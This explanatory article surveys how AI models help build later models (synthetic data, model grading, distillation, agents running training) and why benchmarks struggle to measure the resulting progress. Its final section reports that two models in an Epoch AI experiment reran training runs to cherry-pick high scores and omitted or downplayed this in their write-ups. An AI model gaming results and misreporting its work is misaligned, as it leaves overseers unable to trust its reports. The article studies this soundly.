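# Self-improvement of AI systems: how models help build later models, and why benchmarks run out

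## What it means for one AI model to help build the next, and what a benchmark measures

Self-improvement of AI systems means using existing AI models to help build better ones. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process sets these weights by running through a vast number of examples. Until about 2023, people did nearly all the work around that process. Since then, AI companies have given a growing share of it to their existing models, which write code, produce training examples, grade answers and run experiments. This trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with figures up to mid-2026,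 says this has not happened yet and does not treat it as inevitable.

The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument assumes that such a machine already exists. Today's systems are taking over the work of designing machines one part at a time while people do the rest, so it matters which parts the systems can do.

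### How developers build a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, and companies publish little about how they do it. The development of a small open model is easier to follow. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) documents a model from a Chinese research institute with 7.39 billion weights, far below the frontier. It covers the model's data, its code and where AI agents took part. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor and a computer.

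The ZGCM team first assembled about 4.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, scientific papers, program code and mathematics for the model's general training. To choose the proportions, they trained a much smaller trial model on candidate mixtures and compared the results. Agents did much of the cleaning. An agent received a list of quality requirements, wrote and ran filtering scripts, checked statistics on the remaining data, and revised the scripts until the data met the requirements.

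The developers also need an architecture, the plan of the network. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter for the next step. The ZGCM team compared six versions of attention by training a model with each on 10 billion tokens, then kept the fastest, which predicted text as well as the standard version. An earlier model can write and run the code for such a comparison, but choosing which six designs to test is a different kind of work.

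Pretraining comes next. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, which researchers call the pretraining loss. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Much of the work is keeping the system running. The ZGCM agents could launch jobs, read logs, diagnose failures and change settings on their own. In one case, they measured how data moved through the storage cluster and changed the loading code, which made training substantially faster.

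A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. An earlier model can contribute directly to this stage by writing the examples or grading the outputs.

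The developers test the model between these steps. The ZGCM team built a set of 2,503 short probes, which takes two or three minutes to run, to see what had improved or got worse after each experiment. Language models drafted probes and scoring code, while researchers decided what each probe should cover and approved it. When no program could score an answer, a separate model graded it against a written standard.

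Nine of the team's core contributors then rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task, on a scale from L1, where AI helps with single steps, to L5, where it also picks the research objectives. The team settled on L4 for running experiments and for deployment, where the agent plans and iterates alone within objectives people set. It settled on L2 for designing architectures and for designing learning algorithms, where AI follows procedures people specify, and on L3 for the other seven tasks. Of the 99 individual ratings, one was an L5. These are the opinions of people judging a workflow they had designed around agents, and the ranking of the tasks is probably more trustworthy than the levels.

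### Four degrees of involvement

"AI that builds AI" can describe four different arrangements. In the mildest, AI is a tool for human engineers. A person decides what the training program should do, and a model writes some or all of the code. The help may be large, but it affects the new model only through the program, much as a better compiler would.

Using AI as a source of training data or grades affects the new model more directly, because the old model's outputs shape the new model's weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy. Training a model on its own answers can go further if there is a reliable way to sort good answers from bad. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu,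 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that such training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. A model that learns from its own grades can learn to get higher grades without giving better answers.

AI can also run experiments towards a goal that people have set. AutoResearch, a 2026 system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small example. According to *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), an agent may edit the code that trains a model, including the architecture and the optimisation method, but not the data loading, the evaluator or the five-minute limit on each training run. The agent makes a change, trains the model, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change. It chooses what to try, but people have decided what counts as better and how much computing each attempt may use.

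Full recursive self-improvement requires AI to also choose the goals and build its own successor. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a report for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) found no AI that could produce a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist Schlak interviewed, named two missing pieces: people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI is not good enough at judging whether its own results are right. Yang regards the second as the real gap. An agent that cannot tell a good change from a bad one may get no further than its first loop.

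People disagree about how much it matters that humans still set the direction of AI research. If progress depends mostly on choosing the right problems, an AI without that judgment is little more than a capable assistant. Anthropic takes the other side, arguing in an essay that breakthrough ideas are years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. On this view, AI could speed up its own development considerably while people kept making every important decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that tend to get blurred in this argument: that AI assists research, that better AI then assists it more, and that the research can sustain itself without people. Evidence for the first claim is not yet evidence for the second, partly because saving effort at one stage may not shorten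 the whole development cycle.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, which makes the subject harder to follow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps AI research and the resulting systems help more, and notes that no single machine has to rewrite itself. Anthropic's essay reserves it for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously. Forecasts differ at least partly for this reason. Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* cites an October 2026 report by the firm Gladstone AI in which most of the researchers consulted expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to pursue it, told Schlak in July that he gave it about a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five.

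### Changing the model and changing what surrounds it

An agent can get better without any change to the model inside it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write an agent as

A = (M, H; E)

where M is the model, H is the harness (the instructions, memory, tools and control code around the model) and E is the environment in which the agent works. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or builds itself a better search tool has changed H. The weights in M are exactly what they were, and anyone who takes the model out of that harness loses the gain. Much recent work under the name of self-improvement is of this kind. In software agents the term now covers loops that improve prompts, tools and memory while the model stays frozen, as *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes.

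Liu and colleagues describe one round of improvement with a second formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever the round modifies, Φ is the feedback that guides the change, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep. The subscript k counts the rounds. If I stays the same across rounds, the agent may get better at its tasks while the improver gets no better at finding improvements. The process becomes recursive when X includes the improver. A rising score on programming tasks therefore does not show whether a system has become better at producing its successor, which has to be measured separately.

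### What a benchmark measures

Each of these loops requires a way to tell whether a new version is better, and outside observers need one too. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The ZGCM team built one called Binary Function Search. Each task provides a compiled program, without the names its programmers gave to its parts, and a description of what one function in it does. The agent has to find that function and submit its exact address in the file. It can search the program's text, translate pieces back into readable code and follow references from one function to another. An answer is correct only if it matches the address in a hidden answer key.

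The team ran 50 such tasks. ZGCM-1 solved 31, or 62%. Two much larger models shared the best result, with 38 tasks, or 76%. These scores measure each model together with its tools, and a better search interface might have raised all of them without a change to any model. Each task counts for two percentage points, and if the 50 tasks are a random draw from all such tasks, the standard error on a score of 62% is about seven points. The model GLM-5.1 scored 66%, but a difference of two tasks is very weak evidence about which model is better at this work.

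The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score it allows in practice. In theory that is 100%, but answer keys contain mistakes and some questions have no clear answer. If three of the 50 tasks were faulty, a flawless agent would score 94%. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling, in this case 18 points. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. Researchers have since devised a numerical index of saturation. A benchmark can also fail to distinguish models with very low scores. Apart from ZGCM-1 itself, only one of the small models in the team's comparison solved any tasks. The others scored zero, so the test cannot rank them.

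A benchmark can also mislead even when models still have plenty of room to improve their scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real settings. Many common tests are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and some of their questions have leaked into training data.

### Why faster progress is hard to measure

Testing the claim that AI is speeding up AI development requires a measure of progress that works both before and after the supposed speed-up. Benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they become less able to register progress as scores approach the maximum. If a model family's error rate on some test halves every six months, its scores might run 50%, 75%, 87.5% and then about 94%. Each gain in points is half the previous one, which looks like a slowdown even though the error rate is falling at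 a constant pace. If the highest achievable score is 94%, the next halving won't show up in the scores, and neither would a real acceleration. Researchers who switch to a harder test then have to find a way to link the old scale to the new one.

Even a good measure of progress would not show its cause, because companies also spend more on computing and hire more people, and either could make models improve faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, partly because none tracks the automation of AI research perfectly and one may make up for the weaknesses of another.

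The most direct evidence comes from cases where developers have documented that a particular model wrote data, graded answers or improved code for a later one. These cases establish that it happened, but usually not how much difference it made. Controlled experiments can measure what agents achieve under set conditions by giving them a fixed task, such as making a training program faster, and comparing them with people or earlier models. Real research has vaguer objectives, longer projects and messier feedback, so it is hard to generalize from these experiments to a company's daily work. Company records cover that daily work, but a count of lines of code measures only quantity, and outsiders see just what the company chooses to publish.

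Surveys rely on researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them, and people tend to overestimate this. Trials that compare work with and without AI avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and their results are hard to compare across years because the participants and their skills vary.

To study progress itself, statisticians can examine many benchmarks at once to see when they stop distinguishing between models, and the histories of single tests show why this happens. Capability scales with no top score are meant to measure progress after individual tests have run out, but they require more assumptions about how one test relates to another. Researchers can also use growth models to work out whether improvement would speed up or fade, given assumed values for quantities such as the return on research effort. The conclusions are only as reliable as those values.

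An outside assessor with access to a company's internal evidence can combine several of these. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did this for Anthropic in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

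## Documented ways in which models have helped make later models

Developers have reported using models to write training examples, grade answers, speed up training code and run training jobs for later models. The cases differ in how much the new model inherits from the old one, and only some include a comparison that shows how large the benefit was.

### Generating training data and checking it

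One method uses problems whose answers can be checked. A model attempts each problem many times. A checker compares the final number with an answer key, or runs a submitted program against tests, and discards the failures. Developers then train the next model on the attempts that passed. The old model could produce such answers only some of the time, and the new model learns to produce them more reliably.

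In *STaR* (2022), an early case, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning before answering questions from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. Then they retrained the original GPT-J on all this reasoning and repeated the process with the improved model. The final version scored 72.5%, against 60% for a GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning. It came within a point of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, trained on the same test.

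Some arithmetic shows what the checker contributes. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and makes eight independent attempts at each problem. The chance that all eight fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so about 94% of problems yield at least one right answer. Suppose too that the checker passes every right answer and, by mistake, 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are right and pass, and 35 of the 700 wrong ones slip through. About 10% of the kept answers are wrong, compared with 70% of the raw output. In general, if the model is right with probability p and the checker passes a fraction f of wrong answers, the wrong share of the kept data is

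f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

The same checker does much worse on hard problems. If the model is right only 1% of the time, eight attempts yield a right answer for about 8% of problems, and 83% of the answers that pass are wrong. Filtered data therefore leans towards problems the model could already half solve, and the share of wrong answers is highest where the model has most to learn. If a successor is right half the time, under 5% of the answers that pass the same checker will be wrong. But training rewards every answer that passes, including wrong ones. If 20% of the successor's wrong answers pass, that share rises to 17%. Real checkers can be that loose. The questions in *STaR* had five options, so a blind guess with nonsense reasoning passed one time in five.

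The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the method on a far larger scale for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025), the company first trained a model called R1-Zero to reason purely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. The developers collected a few thousand readable examples, including R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up, and began training a second model on them. After a round of reinforcement learning, that model answered a large set of problems several times each. The developers kept only correct answers without mixed languages or rambling paragraphs, which left about 600,000 worked solutions. They trained the final R1 on these solutions and another 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and similar tasks.

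Model-written text also goes into pretraining. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had a model rewrite factual passages in varied styles to train its Kimi K2 model, and checked the rewrites against the originals. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a score of 23.8% on a set of short factual questions after ten passes over the original text, compared with 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewrites. The amount of training was similar, so the variety of wording probably accounts for most of the five-point difference.

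### Grading answers against written principles

Much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against a known correct answer, so in 2022 developers usually paid people to compare pairs of answers and trained the model towards the preferred ones. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of that human work with a model's judgments.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method with two stages. In the first, a model that is already helpful answers a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. It then criticises its answer against a principle picked at random from a written list, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model gives two answers to each prompt, and a separate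 model estimates which one better fits a principle. Its estimate, say 80% for one answer and 20% for the other, becomes a training label. A scoring model learns from these labels, and the fine-tuned model learns to produce answers that score well.

People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, so the AI labels covered only harmlessness. Human raters judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels alone and about as helpful. It was also less evasive when it refused. Bai and colleagues also found that too much training against the scores made the assistant preachy. It began adding the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers to harmful prompts, presumably because the scoring model gave them higher scores.

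Developers have since used models to grade qualities other than harmlessness. xAI said it used frontier reasoning models as graders to train the style, personality and helpfulness of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) also lists grades from models among the model's reinforcement learning rewards. Moonshot's Kimi K2 graded itself by comparing pairs of its own answers against written standards such as clarity and relevance. Moonshot kept retraining the grader on tasks with checkable answers, to tie its judgments to something outside the model. This is a sensible precaution, but skill at grading mathematics may not carry over to grading essays. A grader with the same blind spots as the model it grades will also miss the mistakes that result.

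### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the model doesn't have to find better answers by itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without reinforcement learning. One of the six was a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek also trained a separate copy of the same base model by large-scale reinforcement learning, which required it to find good reasoning itself. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the distilled copy scored 72.6%, the reinforcement learning copy scored 47%, and R1 scored 79.8%. Distillation also took much less computation than the reinforcement learning.

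Developers can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model without access to its weights, even if the rival objects. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Llama model from Meta on 52,000 examples. They generated the examples with an OpenAI model, through its public interface, for less than $500.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tests of skills that the training examples did not cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more readily than its knowledge. The DeepSeek result is stronger, probably because its examples contained long worked solutions to the same kind of problem as those on the test.

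Distillation needs a stronger teacher, but it can be part of a loop in which two lines of models help train each other. DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model. DeepSeek then used V3 to judge some of the candidate answers in the data for the finished R1.

### Writing faster code for training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, can change the program that trains a model, not the training data (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and returns a score. The system puts earlier versions and their scores into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models propose edits. The evaluator scores each edited program, and the system stores the better ones in a database to use in later prompts. This cycle can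 run thousands of times without a person reading the code.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a routine that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. Such multiplication takes up much of a neural network's computing time. A chip has to cut the tables into tiles that fit its fast memory, and the best way to cut them depends on their shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tiles. The team scored candidate rules on half of a set of realistic shapes and tested the result on the other half, to check that it worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The routines ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's engineers had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

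The 23% speed-up shortens the routines' running time by about 19%. If that cuts total training time by 1%, the routines account for only about a twentieth of the total, and even reducing their running time to zero would save only about 5%. AI that keeps improving one component will therefore soon save little additional time, because the rest of training takes as long as before.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which is a lot of hardware at Google's scale. The gains are real and well measured, since a program's speed can be timed directly. Novikov and colleagues call them moderate, though, and say a gain takes months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The method also depends on a fast and trustworthy evaluator. An engineer can time a multiplication routine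 in seconds, but evaluating a new idea for pretraining takes longer.

### Debugging and running the training itself

In 2026 companies began to describe models as participants in their own development. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the new coding agent the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". In practice, researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training of later ones, track patterns during training and propose fixes. The early versions also built tools that let researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of its predecessors.

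Some of the work OpenAI describes did not change the model's weights. Engineers used Codex to adapt the model's harness and to find out why the system was reusing too little of its stored computation. One researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done per turn. GPT‑5.3‑Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions and happy or unhappy replies, ran them over all the session logs, and concluded that users were happier and the agent made more progress. Because the model was measuring its own improvement, it helps that anyone with the logs can check these rules.

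In July, during the launch of the GPT‑5.6 family, OpenAI said its flagship, Sol, had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, after Luna's pretraining a researcher sent Sol a loosely worded request to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that it was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this.

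Her colleague Jason Liu soon narrowed the claim. He said most of the settings came from Sol's own post-training, and Sol's job was to adapt them to Luna and run the training. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. He still called it "a huge deal", which is fair for a single request, though adapting mostly existing settings is far less than designing a training method.

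Luna is also weaker than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 57.9% on a set of AI research tasks, while Luna scored 41.9%, almost level with the previous flagship, GPT‑5.5. Sol therefore set up the training of a model that is worse than itself at AI research, whereas recursive self-improvement requires a model to help build a better one.

GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is closer to that pattern because it is stronger than the models that helped make it. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said in a briefing that earlier models had played a major role in supervising Astra's training, for the first time at the company. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) gives the same account. Neither report specifies whether "supervising" meant watching logs and restarting failed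 jobs, which saves staff time, or grading Astra's outputs, which shapes what Astra learned.

Other developers make similar statements with even less detail. MiniMax, a Chinese company, announced in March 2026 that its M2.7 was its first model to participate deeply in "its own evolution". The model updated its own memory, built dozens of skills to help with reinforcement learning experiments, and revised its harness in response to the results. Much of this changed the harness rather than the weights, although the experiments may have contributed to the weights too. The same month, Musk said of xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026), but the quoted remark doesn't specify which tasks people no longer do.

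John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that models have played supporting roles of this kind for years, mainly by writing code for the systems that train the next generation. In 2026, developers are handing over more of a job at once, though people still do much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes staff increasingly using agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, but hardly at all for high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. According to November figures in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished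 models. Anthropic's developers, according to Schlak, still check model-written code line by line because the model too often invents something that does not work.

### Whether training on model output degrades later models

The main objection to training models on other models' output is that errors should build up over the generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for that data, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more and more text that the original model would hardly ever have written. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

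Part of the cause is sampling. If a fact appears on average once in every 1,000 passages, and each generation learns from 1,000 passages written by the last, the chance that a given batch lacks the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only from a batch without the fact cannot recover it. Rare material disappears first, and the output drifts towards what was already common. Each model also adds its own mistakes, which the next one learns.

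The experiment is sound, but its main condition is harsher than normal practice because each generation was trained only on its predecessor's output and nobody removed the bad samples. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in the training set, the damage was minor.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on that output plus all earlier data, including the original real data. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, they calculated the error exactly. It grows in proportion to the number of generations when the data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error when the data accumulates. This is because the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pool by generation n and its effect on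 the error shrinks as 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6 however many terms are added. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same pattern. However, the pool grows every generation, so training on all of it takes more and more compute.

Filtering a model's outputs can also help prevent model collapse, because the checker adds information the generator lacks. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that discarding wrong outputs, or picking the best of several, could prevent collapse even with an imperfect checker. This fits DeepSeek's experience with R1. Collapse therefore looks like a risk of careless data handling rather than something that rules out self-improvement. But checking for correctness doesn't preserve variety. If every kept solution uses the same standard method, the next model may score higher while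 losing the unusual approaches that a harder problem would need.

### How much better the successor became

A few of these cases include a proper comparison. *STaR* used a GPT-J trained without generated reasoning, DeepSeek used a second copy of the same 32-billion-weight model, and Moonshot used the unrewritten text. All three compared training methods on models or runs small enough to repeat. The claims about frontier models lack such comparisons. GPT‑5.3‑Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 64% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.2‑Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it gained less than half a point. To learn how much of either change came from the model's help with its own training, OpenAI would have had to train a second model with the same data and computing power but without that help, which no company is likely to pay for at the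 frontier.

Astra was the first OpenAI model that earlier models played a major role in supervising. It was also the company's largest training run, using more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios. Franzen reports that Clark told reporters Astra's jump in capability over Sol was larger than Sol's over earlier models. The supervision by earlier models, the larger training run, or both could have produced that larger jump.

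Companies also choose which examples to publish, and are unlikely to include an agent that wasted a week of computing on a bad fix in a launch announcement. Estimates of time saved don't show whether a model was finished earlier. The two weeks that Sol saved on Luna brought the model forward only if everything else was ready. Even AlphaEvolve's 1%, the best-measured figure for any frontier model here, is a saving in training time. Google could have used it to finish training Gemini sooner or to train it for longer, and only longer training would have made a better model.

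## Experiments that set AI agents to improve a model

Experiments can provide the comparison that company announcements lack. Their results range from agents doing far better than a skilled researcher to agents achieving almost nothing. The tasks also vary, from speeding up a short program to answering an open research question.

### Making training code faster

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

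A 52-fold speed-up cuts the program's running time to less than 2% of the original, which is possible only if the original code wasted nearly all of its time. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain, by contrast, came on routines that Google's engineers had already tuned. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone, since every model started from the same code. The comparison with the human result is looser, because a researcher with a week instead of a day might get well past a 4-fold speed-up.

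Public contests called speedruns start from better code, because many people have already worked on it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set level of error in the shortest time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that four recent improvements are labelled as made with help from AI systems. The same post counts Muon, a new algorithm for adjusting the weights, among the deeper human contributions. Muon cut the training time by 21% in October 2024.

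Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a version of this contest without giving its agents internet access, because its earlier agents had struggled to come up with new ideas and may have focused too much on existing entries. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning entries all resembled published ones.

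### Turning a small pretrained model into an assistant

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out post-training. The agent receives a small pretrained model, a target test (in competition mathematics or medical conversation, for example) and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to write the training program and find or create the data itself, then hand in a trained model.

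In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model with about 4 billion weights to write short Python functions. It gathered about 203,000 examples and started training, but training timed out after almost six hours with nine hours still to go. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found the missing file that had stopped the trained model from loading, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger training run. The model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37%. The agent's own model use cost less than $5.

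The full benchmark pairs four pretrained models with seven tests. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training adds fewer points, so a test with a 20-point gain counts twice as much as one with a 40-point gain. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The pretrained models scored 7.5% without further training, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%.

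Much of the agent's gain was easy to get. A pretrained model may know the answer but fail because it responds in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained models' average rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without further training. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap to the developers' versions when measured from 7.5%, but only about 15% when measured from 18.1%.

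Agents beat the models' developers on a few individual skills. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve the score on this test.

Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four pretrained models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the official version. Sol closed 79% of the gap, although a result on one model is not directly comparable with the March average over four. Sol's version beat the official one on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but fell far short on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%).

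These scores depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores by organising the agent's work, for example by recording earlier attempts at preparing data or by separating planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo instead produces many post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model on agents' attempts at them and build the skill into its weights.

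### A test of the wider development process

RSI Bench covers more of the work of building a model. Yi and Gosai (2026) presented it in December in *Introducing RSI Bench* for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing architectures and speeding up finished models. Each task comes with a working baseline and a budget of up to 12 H100-hours (one H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour). The agent can check its progress with a validation script any number of times. Scale then grades the submission on a hidden test.

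The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves. If the baseline scores b, the agent scores s and the best possible score is m, then

gap closed = (s − b) / (m − b)

On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, and the maximum is 100%. An agent that reaches 74% gains 63 of the 89 available points, for a score of 71%. An agent whose result falls below the baseline gets a negative score, and an invalid submission gets zero.

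Scale tested 13 models, giving each three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On the pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement is not yet happening. This fits the other evidence, but the 29.7% figure does not measure how close models are to it.

One reason is that the best possible score may be out of reach. For some tasks it is a loss of zero, which no model can achieve when predicting text because the next word is often a matter of chance. If a pretraining task started from a loss of 3.0, cutting it to 2.8 would be a substantial achievement but would close only 7% of the gap. This way of scoring may partly explain the low pretraining scores. Scale's reviewers also admitted only tasks that were still hard for frontier models, which lowers the average. The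 score compares an agent with a baseline program, so it does not show how a human researcher would do with the same 12 hours of computing.

### Answering research questions

Anthropic has also compared Claude with humans on a research problem. It asked a group of Claude agents to investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The study scored methods much as RSI Bench does, with the weak supervisor's own performance as the floor and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers as the ceiling.

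Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%. They used about $18,000 of computing over a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times the hours that two people work in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found methods that particularly suited the small test models.

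For a more demanding comparison, the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

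By a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after comparing the methods at similar running times and excluding gains that did not come from the method itself. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought essentially no gain.

Both models' write-ups looked better than their results. When their methods failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. This can produce a higher score even if the method is useless. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the typical run. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats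 only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone relying on such an agent would have to check all its results, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

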